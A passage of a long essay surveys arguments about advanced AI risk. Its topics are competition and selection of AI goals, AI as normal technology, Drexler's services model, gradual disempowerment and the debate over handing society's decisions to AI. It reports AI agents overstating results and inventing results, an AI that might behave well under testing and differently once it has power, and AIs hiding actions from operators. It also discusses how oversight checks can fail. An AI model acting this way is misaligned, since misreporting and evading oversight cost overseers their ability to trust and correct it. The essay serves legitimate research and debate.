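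The essay mainly argues that a narrow goal puts an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact every time its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to resist changes that would make its motives more adaptable, while competing with AIs that had no such problems. Intelligence is useful in nearly every way of life, unlike a claw, which helps an animal in only one, so the essay predicts that the winners will be agents that keep improving their intelligence. It adds that human goals have grown broader as people have pursued them with more intelligence. For example, the urge to explore the next valley now leads people to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

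The burden's effect depends on its size and on how long the competition lasts. Suppose two AIs would each double their resources every year, but one loses 1 percent a year to maintaining its interest in paperclips. After ten years it has about 90 percent as much as its rival, and after 500 years it has less than 1 percent as much. But the loss might be far smaller. A paperclip maximizer could put off deciding exactly what a paperclip is until it had no rivals left. Until then, it could behave just like an AI that loved intelligence, so competition couldn't favor either one.

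The essay replies that an agent's motives also have to survive its own reflection. It argues that a mind able to conquer the world would very likely notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the mind could notice this and not care. Most people who learn that their love for their children came from evolution don't love them any less.

The essay gives more weight to the objection that an AI with a stupid goal might need to win only once, because it could then suppress every competitor. It answers that staying in control would be hard, since the AI would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. This shows that the AI would still need intelligence, but not that it would have to value intelligence for its own sake. In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that ants do very well without being clever, and that if small programs could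 copy themselves using few resources, huge numbers of simple agents might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could wreck their environment if they were.

The author says what would count against the argument. One example is highly capable models that keep the literal goals they were trained on as their understanding of the world changes. Another is agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents devoted to intelligence in complex environments.

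Like Hendrycks, the author expects competition to reward traits that need not include any concern for humans. Another reader commented that an AI able to reflect on itself might soon value itself more than it valued people. The author agreed, and said the essay was not meant to show that peaceful coexistence was likely. The author hopes instead that a universe full of growing intelligence might contain understanding and beauty even if humans were no longer important in it.

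### Less danger or a different danger

The moral realist and Kantian arguments would lower the risk if they were sound, but how much they lowered it would depend on what morality requires. If morality required as much happiness as possible, a perfectly moral AI might replace us with beings that were easier to make happy. The risk would also depend on when the AI discovered ethics. If it did so a year after taking over the world, it might be too late to undo the harm.

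Petersen's argument would be more reassuring, because his AI takes human goals into account while still working out its own. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent before considering his argument might lower it to 14 percent based on his 30 percent estimate.

The obliqueness thesis mostly changes the problem developers face. An AI might lose its values, whether good or bad, as it became more intelligent, so tests on today's version would be weaker evidence of what a later version would want. The Minecraft example suggests that capable AIs may come to value resources for their own sake, and would then seek them even when the resources had no other use.

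The selection argument, if sound, makes both a universe full of paperclips and a kind superintelligence less likely. An AI that wanted to protect humans would have to keep its idea of human welfare as its understanding of the world changed, and use resources on humans that its rivals could use for themselves. If competition eliminates AIs that care about paperclips because that goal puts them at a disadvantage, it should also eliminate AIs that care about people.

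## The view that AI will stay a tool, a service or an institution

Most of the arguments so far are about what an advanced AI with aims of its own would want. Other researchers think AI could transform the world without any such AI appearing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expects AI to take the form of many specialized services. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare language models to markets, print and government offices. None of these researchers has to refute the orthogonality thesis. They can accept that a paperclip maximizer is possible, because it can't harm anyone unless somebody builds it and it gains power.

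### How a capability reaches the world

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They don't mean that AI is trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its largest effects will take decades. A new method changes little until somebody turns it into a product, and the product changes little until people and organizations rearrange their work around it. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides the process into four stages:

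| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps professionals | Being able to do a task is not the same as doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
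| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

Electricity went through the same stages. Electric dynamos did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by putting electric power into old buildings. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

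Reliability holds back many AI products. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time, unless it can notice and fix its mistakes. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers also have to learn slowly. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that used, as one of its inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool had looked accurate in testing, but it missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

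A product can have many users and still be used little. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. This raised labor productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that an hour of work with AI produces as much as about an hour and a quarter without it. Use has grown a great deal since then. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day.

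Their best example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016.

### Control without good values

People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a capable enough AI will gain power, so they try to give it good values. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power. They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as regular audits, automatic shutoffs, making actions reversible, and giving each system access only to what its job requires. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon start approving without checking, or the company would lose to a less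 careful competitor. They expect a growing share of human work to be telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them.

They also think ordinary business practice would catch a paperclip maximizer early. Suppose a company tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The company would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of anything important.

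That should work against an AI that takes orders too literally, because the fault shows up in small jobs. It works less well against an AI that behaves properly during tests and differently once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AIs to look for signs of it. How much this helps depends on how good those methods become, and some AIs have already hidden what they were doing from the people running them.

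Hendrycks expects competition to wear down safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the careful company, Waymo, did best. Regulators revoked the license of its more aggressive rival Cruise, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media companies were not rewarded for care in this way. When a car hits someone, it is clear whose car it was, whereas researchers still argue about what harm social media feeds have done. Hendrycks could be right about industries where harm is hard to establish. He also worries about armies, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

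*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree, because their claim is about what limits AI's power. They say these limits are largely outside the AI, in laws, organizations and the time real experiments take, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself without human help.

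### Can AI do AI research?

AI companies say they are already starting to automate AI research. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller one, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* also reports Anthropic's statement that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that humans make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Neither company said it had fully automated research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

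Developers can easily check whether a program runs faster, but it is harder to judge whether a line of research is worth pursuing. To test whether AI agents can make that judgment, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

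They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. The agents' first ideas were also good and resembled the human authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other abandoned six approaches in fourteen hours and then argued that no such method could work, which Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called "a huge leap."

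Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. Two projects is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The research team included Narayanan and Kapoor, and it disclosed that some core members are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The team released the reviews and logs so that others could check its judgment. The graders also made specific complaints, such as hand-picked examples and conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, so dislike of AI is unlikely to explain the scores.

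Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a similar result by a different method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The models had never seen the human technique, which lets an AI teach itself from its past mistakes. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated these results, whereas the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned ambitious claims and hedged the rest.

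In an August 2026 post on these findings, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, used Amdahl's law to explain why a few remaining weaknesses could matter so much. The law comes from computer engineering. If AI can do a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half the work of AI research a hundred times faster, the research as a whole only doubles in speed, because people still need the same time for the other half. Narayanan and Kapoor have this small gain in mind. But if AI can speed up 90 percent of the work that much, research goes about nine times faster, and at 99 percent it goes about fifty times faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on how much of the work AI can't do, and that share is shrinking. Companies have since improved on the models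 used in both tests, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that companies might make considerable progress on easily checked tasks alone, though they doubt it would be explosive.

The agents' use of their budgets bears on another part of the risk argument, instrumental convergence, which is the expectation that a capable agent will gather resources and use them for its goal. Both Claude agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, though their instructions encouraged them to use it, and one declared itself finished seven hours early even though its own AI reviewer had just rejected its paper. GPT-5.6 Sol used up its money in just over two days, leaving too little to write the paper properly. This looks more like poor management than relentless maximizing, and better training may well correct it.

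### A world of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the habit of imagining a superintelligence as a single rational agent, an idea that began as an idealized picture of human decision makers. He proposes comprehensive AI services instead. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document is an example. People could have general intelligence in the form of a very large collection of services, including services that develop new ones, even if no single system had lasting goals. Drexler's argument doesn't rely on AI research being slow or difficult to automate.

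On this model, a city that wanted a barrier against storm floods might build it as follows:

1. The city's engineers write down what the barrier must do, such as holding back a five-meter surge and letting ships through. A drafting service asks about anything they forgot, such as whether fish need to pass.
2. Design services from several suppliers each receive the requirements, a fixed amount of computing time and a deadline. Each returns a design and stops.
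3. Other services look for faults. One simulates storms, one checks the costs and one tries to find ways the gates could jam.
4. The engineers compare the surviving designs and the city council chooses one.
5. Planning services order steel and schedule the machines. Each has a spending limit and reports to a named engineer.
6. After construction, a monitoring service closes the gates when the water reaches a level the engineers have set. A simple float switch does the same if the service fails.

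The project could take more skill than any human engineer has, but no part of it would need to care whether the city had a barrier. Wanting to survive or gain influence would not make a design service better at its job.

The checks in the third step matter most, and they depend on the services being different from one another. Suppose each of three reviewing services misses 10 percent of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same fault only once in a thousand. But if all three come from the same language model, they may miss the same kinds of fault. If 5 percent of dangerous faults are of a kind that none of them can detect, the combined check will miss about fifty times as many as it would if the misses were independent.

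Kirgis and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence about this kind of checking, because each main agent delegated work to subagents. In five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it each time. A separate AI reviewer also rejected every draft and pointed out many of the faults that human graders later found. These results are encouraging, although both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them. But the main agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of fixing the faults. In the flood project, someone would still have to notice when every design was bad and the approach needed to change.

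The usual objection to Drexler is that customers will want agents. A city would rather pay for one agent that builds the barrier from start to finish than manage forty services. An agent that can act without waiting for approval is also faster, so a company that uses one may beat a company that doesn't. Drexler anticipated this demand. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk at the effective altruism conference EA Global, he said that agents in his picture "are not central, they are products." A city could buy an agent to manage its project, with a budget and an end date, without making AI as a whole into an agent.

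Drexler's reply shows that people can have very capable AI without a single agent that has long-term ends, but not that nobody will make one. An AI project manager that works for eight years, handles surprises and supervises many contractors is much closer to what worries Ngo than a translation service is, because its goals could extend beyond the task. Narayanan and Kapoor also see the temptation to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, and expect the risk of damaging errors to limit it. That seems right while agents are unreliable. As agents make fewer mistakes, buyers will have less reason to limit what they delegate, including buyers who would not notice if an agent's goals had changed.

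The order in which AI services and general agents arrive may matter more. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah 2019), a summary of Drexler's report, explains that services could automate AI research and set off an intelligence explosion before anyone built a general agent. People would then already have superhuman services to help them find and contain a dangerous agent, an advantage chimpanzees lacked when humans appeared.

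### Language models as libraries and markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues think that even calling a language model an agent is a mistake. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), they describe the models as a new way for people to use what other people have learned. Writing, print and internet search, which they call cultural technologies, do this too. Markets, democracies and bureaucracies are social technologies, which reduce what huge numbers of people know to something simple enough to act on.

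Prices are their clearest example. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and builders on another continent use less copper without ever hearing about the mine. The price leaves out almost everything about the flood except what the builders need. A language model likewise compresses an enormous amount of text, losing much of the detail but remaining useful. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with millions of earlier letter writers, along with the workers who rated the model's answers. On the same view, people see a character in the chatbot because stories have always used characters to pass on information, and chatbots are the successors of characters like Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

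They grant that an artificial system could in principle explore the world, revise its beliefs and set itself new goals, as humans do. In 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from human abilities, and that making language models larger would not close the gap. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Farrell and Shalizi, still calls it a category error to see the models as early forms of self-motivated agents.

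The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did things no library catalog could do. They worked for days, rented computers, chose experiments and changed their plans when results came in. When a new result seemed to overturn the main finding of the paper on tables of data, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the claim by Farrell and his co-authors that language models have no conception of truth and falsity and "simply sample and generate text and images."

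They could reply that people supplied the question, the budget and the software that kept the agent running, and that everything it knew about research came from human writing. All of that is true, but the system still steers toward an outcome, which is the sense of agency that matters for risk. A company is made of contracts, habits and other people's knowledge, and it still pursues profit. The reply does support the 2026 essay's narrower claim that the models don't motivate themselves, since the agents had no project of their own to return to after the six days.

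The comparison with institutions isn't especially comforting. Farrell and his co-authors recall that before 2008 central banks followed a few key measures of the economy and paid little attention to housing, where trouble was building up. The financial crisis that followed did enormous damage, though no hostile mind caused it. Societies eventually learned to restrain markets and print through protections such as deposit insurance and libel laws, but only because people fought for them over a long time.

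### Losing influence without an enemy

Institutions might also stop serving people because they no longer need them, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think humans could permanently lose control of their future through many small, sensible decisions, even if no AI ever tried to take control. Unlike the five-step argument for catastrophe, their argument doesn't depend on an AI wanting the wrong things or seeking power.

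They argue that institutions treat people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Culture has also spread through human minds, so ideas that ruined everyone who held them tended not to last. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, each company or government has a good reason to use it, and people lose a little leverage each time one does.

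Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and purchases. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If 90 percent came from taxes on the profits of automated companies instead, the government could wait out the strike. Political scientists have made a similar argument about countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers can ignore their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to resist losing it in another. For instance, rich automated companies can lobby for favorable laws, while AI-made news and entertainment shape what voters think of those laws.

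Retired people are a problem for this argument. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have more political influence than the young because more of them vote. People who lost their jobs to AI could also still vote. But pensioners live among working children and neighbors who expect to retire themselves. They have also never had to defend their rights against a state that could do without human police and soldiers. Voting might protect people for a long time, but this has not yet been tested in a society where people have no economic or military importance.

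Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline more seriously than a takeover by AI, but think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. If human work shifts toward specifying and overseeing what AI does, institutions will still need people. But *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan himself has imagined AI making most decisions for Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. An executive in that position could still overrule the AI. But he would have little reason to if its advice was nearly always better than his own judgment and rival companies followed their own AIs' advice without delay, and his shareholders might replace him if he did.

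Oversight must also employ a great many people to give the public any leverage. If a company that once employed 50,000 people needs only 500 to supervise its AI systems, humans are still in charge of it in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor intend, but the other 49,500 can no longer influence it by threatening to stop work.

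## The view that humans and AI will live together, merge or follow one another

Some people expect AI to become much more than a tool or an institution, but think it is wrong to picture it as a rival. They compare it to a partner in the same organism, a fellow creature, a mother or a child. Most of them accept that AI may become more powerful than humans, so they need some other reason to expect the relationship to go well, or a reason not to mind if humans lose their place.

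### A partnership like the origin of complex cells

Roughly two billion years ago, one single-celled organism took in another without digesting it. The descendants of the one inside became mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells of animals and plants. Biologists call such an event a major evolutionary transition, and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that the arrival of AI is another. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, takes three features of these transitions from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry:

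1. Things that could once reproduce by themselves join into a larger whole, and can then reproduce only as part of it.
2. The parts divide the work, and the whole becomes more efficient as they specialize.
3. New ways of storing and passing on information support the whole, and give natural selection something new to act on.

For the first feature, Agüera y Arcas points to how much people and machines already depend on each other. A nuclear weapon that exploded high above the United States could destroy most of the country's electronics without hurting anyone directly. In 1924 that would not have been a catastrophe, because essential systems were mostly mechanical. Today pumps, farms and trucks would stop, and a great many people would die. AI in turn depends on people and on the crops and culture that sustain them.

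Until the 2020s, people did all the complex thinking, while computers mostly stored information and ran fixed programs. AIs now do some of that thinking. Trained models are the new store of information, and they compress what an enormous number of people have learned. Agüera y Arcas therefore counts AI as human intelligence, whether or not a model resembles any individual person.

The first feature fits AI worst. People can still have children without AI. AI can't yet reproduce without people, who build the chips and the power stations, but that could change once robots do this work. A complex cell holds together because neither partner can survive alone. Humans and AI would lack that mutual dependence if AI learned to manage without people after people had forgotten how to manage without AI.

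### Pecking orders

Agüera y Arcas thinks people fear AI largely because they imagine a pecking order with themselves at the top. Monkeys of the same species compete for food and mates, and a ranking spares them constant fights because each animal knows who would win. He sees little sense in extending such a ranking to other species. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether farmers or wheat are in charge, since farmers seem to control the wheat but also spend their lives looking after it. An AI is not a fellow ape and has no reason to compete with us for food or mates.

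He admits that AI differs from wheat in an important way, because a language model can imitate a domineering person. It has to model human behavior to deal with us. Sydney, a personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023, could be jealous, controlling and possessive when people prompted it. He therefore allows that it isn't necessarily absurd to ask whether AI will be our boss. Like Heylighen, he finds chatbots too servile.

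This is a fairly good answer to Altman's prediction of a fight for dominance, as long as no AI picks up the ambition to dominate from human writing. It doesn't answer Russell, because gorillas lost their forests to people without ever competing with them for rank.

Agüera y Arcas also doubts the usual story because, he argues, nothing alive maximizes a single score as the paperclip maximizer does. If every option has a fixed value v, and an agent only ever moves to something better, it can't return to where it started, because v(B) > v(A) and v(C) > v(B) imply v(C) > v(A). But people do return to options they have left. In an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, a man sets out to buy the simplest model of a car for $2,089. Power steering costs only a little more, so he adds it, then a radio, then power brakes, until the price reaches $2,593. He may then decide that the extras aren't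 worth $504 and go back to the simplest model.

The man isn't maximizing one fixed score, but somebody might still build a machine that does. A species can also destroy others without maximizing anything. Humans, for example, want many different things and often change their minds, yet they have driven many species extinct.

### What can happen to a partner

Even a real symbiosis may be bad for the individuals in it, and Agüera y Arcas himself gives some of the best examples. He cites the anthropologist James C. Scott's argument that farming damaged people's health and freedom for most of the past ten thousand years, though their numbers grew. A large population doesn't show that its members live well, as battery chickens illustrate. He also defends the Luddites, the British workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. They had helped to develop the new machines and wanted to keep their livelihoods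 while the work changed, but factory owners found it more profitable to get rid of the workers. Technology later made most people better off, after about a century of grueling work in factories and mines.

A different danger is that people could last for a very long time inside a larger system that they don't control, as mitochondria have. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria, which typically have thousands of genes. Human mitochondria have 37, and the cell's nucleus holds most of the instructions for building them. They are among the most successful things in the history of life, but they can't survive outside the cell.

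The biology does support the more modest hope that what came before a transition can survive it. Bacteria still thrive alongside complex cells, and solitary insects alongside social ones, while gorillas survive where people have left them habitat.

### Fellow creatures and bears

Carlsmith uses the second species argument, but he regrets that it leaves out much of what a meeting between species can involve. He thinks the words "tool" and "competitor" bring to mind power and fear, and he wants to include "fellow-creature" as well. His example is Craig Foster, the filmmaker in the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, who dived every day in a South African kelp forest until a wary octopus reached out and touched his hand. People could approach an AI with the same care and curiosity before they knew whether it was conscious.

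Foster had little to fear from an octopus, but Carlsmith's other example, Timothy Treadwell, spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska. He petted the bears, talked to them, and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site said Treadwell had acted as though he were working with people in bear costumes.

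Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, even though one of them ate him. AI differs from the bears in that it can seem more like us than it is, because developers train it to seem human and it may have its own reasons to appear so. An AI may be funny and gracious, and may understand people better than their friends do, without wishing them well.

In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith considers how people might live beside minds that want something pointless. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who mainly want to spend their own money on paperclips. They stack boxes of paperclips in their backyards, and the rich ones own whole warehouses of them. In a liberal society this is their own business, just as collecting stamps would be.

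The example separates two fears about AI that people usually combine. The first is that AIs will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments, and nearly every society already has strong rules against that. The second is that AIs will steer the future toward things we find worthless. If they do this legally, it is much less clear that liberal principles give us grounds to stop them.

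The second fear could come true peacefully. Suppose the sect starts with 1 percent of all wealth, and its wealth grows by 10 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 percent. It will own half of everything after 70 years and 88 percent after 100. A society could tax the sect, as Carlsmith mentions, but only if it could still enforce its laws. He says that only force and ethics make a boundary hold, and in Yudkowsky's scenario the AIs have all the force and no ethics.

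*Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (Degroot, 2026) argues that humans should also adapt to the needs of AIs, which may turn out to be our "synthetic descendants." Degroot sees similarities to colonialism in how people use increasingly capable machines, and hopes that a less exploitative relationship could give humanity a bright future alongside more capable minds. If AIs have interests, treating them well may be right for its own sake. But kindness didn't save Timothy Treadwell from the bears he lived among, and it will make people safer from AIs only if the AIs respond to it.

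### Joining one team

Altman's remedy for a conflict between humans and AI as two species was to merge them. In the blog post where he predicted the conflict, he wrote that the merger had already begun, since phones direct what people do and search engines shape what they think. The Axios reporter Mills (2026) writes in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Elon Musk has also backed technology that would add computing power to the human brain so that people keep an advantage.

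A brain implant could help a person and an AI exchange information faster, but it wouldn't make either of them loyal to the other. Altman wanted a team whose members all care about each other, which would require building an AI that cares about people. Anyone who knew how to do that would have much less need for the implant. The merger would also have to include nearly everyone. If only rich people could join, everyone else would face a rival that was stronger than before and had human ambitions.

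The human half would also be slow. Suppose the machine half of a merged person refers 1,000 decisions a day to the human half, which spends one minute on each. That takes 16 hours and 40 minutes, the whole waking day. A competitor who approved everything without looking could act much sooner.

Something similar has happened in chess. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, began promoting games between human-computer teams in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat a program playing alone. Programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. The human half of a merger would still matter, because the purpose of merging is to make the human's life go well. But once the human half adds nothing to the team's performance, it has to rely on the machine half's goodwill.

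### Machines as mothers

Geoffrey Hinton proposed a source for that goodwill at the Ai4 conference in August 2025. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He thought that superintelligent machines would find ways around any attempt to keep them submissive, and that developers should therefore try to give them something like maternal instincts. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to give machines such instincts.

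Hinton's idea of a superintelligence that cares about us depends on separability, at least in its weak form. If a superintelligence could be devoted to paperclips, it could also be devoted to us. He expects most caring AIs to refuse to give up their caring instinct, because they would not want us to die. Yudkowsky and Soares's imaginary AI turns down happiness for a similar reason, because accepting it would mean fewer titanium cubes.

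The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought Hinton had misframed the problem and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic to Hinton. He wanted engineers to build fixed objectives and guardrails into AI. These would include empathy, but also submission to humans, which Hinton had given up on.

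An AI modelled on a mother could still pose risks. Mothers usually care far more about their own children than about other people's, so an AI with a faithful copy of the maternal instinct might be devoted to its developers, or to the next AI it helped to build. Good mothers also often overrule their babies, partly so that the babies will grow up to run their own lives. Humanity might never get to do that if the AI always knew better.

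### Machines as children

Other people see the machines as the children. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected our artificial offspring to take over the world from us. The economist Robin Hanson argues that much of the fear of AI is a fear of the future. He says our biological descendants will probably have values that would shock us, as ours would shock our ancestors, and he doubts that we should favor biological descendants so strongly over artificial ones.

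Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks AI will inevitably succeed humans. He argues that no authority can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power and resources over time. He thinks we can choose to see these AIs as our offspring and be proud of them.

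In October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader." Altman had used the phrase "biological bootloader" for the fate he hoped a merger would prevent. Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Musk's post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Teslo (2026) finds the same idea in an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" (*Handing over humanity*).

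Most people who worry about AI would consider this succession the catastrophe they fear, described in more cheerful terms. Sutton's argument that it is inevitable doesn't answer their objection, because something inevitable can still be terrible. Hanson's argument is harder to dismiss, because human values do change. But they normally change without one generation killing the one before it. Our great-grandchildren will also almost certainly know what love and boredom are, and nobody can promise that an AI will.

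A paperclip maximizer would also be our descendant, in the sense that we had built it. Anyone who would welcome only some machines as successors therefore has to make sure that the successors have good values, which is the same problem that others are trying to solve.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Humans might also survive and let AI run the world for them, which people in San Francisco call "handover." The writer Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo objects that democracy would mean little in such a world, that most of humanity has not agreed to it, and that nobody has explained how we could be sure enough that the AI is benevolent.

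In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry hold this view because they think this replacement is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on the lecture, Ball notes that he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

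On November 22, after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wanted a technology that gives all humans more agency (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He also accused the industry of lazy thinking for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left (IANS, 2026, *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving*). Altman said the same month that he wanted people to have agency over the future.

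Three days later, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that people ought to drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical.

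Mills also listed remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when discussing decisions on which lives or safety depend. In 2024, he imagined AIs leading research and giving orders to human scientists, and an economy in which AIs distribute resources. But he also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

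Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026), he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He was more open to letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software, because this could save many lives. He would consider limits on AIs that build more powerful AIs, and a slower rollout where people need time to adapt to losing jobs. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products."

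The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks, because a passenger still chooses the destination, anyone can count the crashes, and a legislature can take the cars off the road. People can't count the failures of a budget or a constitution in the same way, because they disagree about what it should achieve. If intelligence is skill at reaching goals and can be separated from human values, an AI's ability gives us no reason to let it choose the goals. Alexander's case for handover therefore depends almost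 entirely on his condition that the AI be fully aligned.

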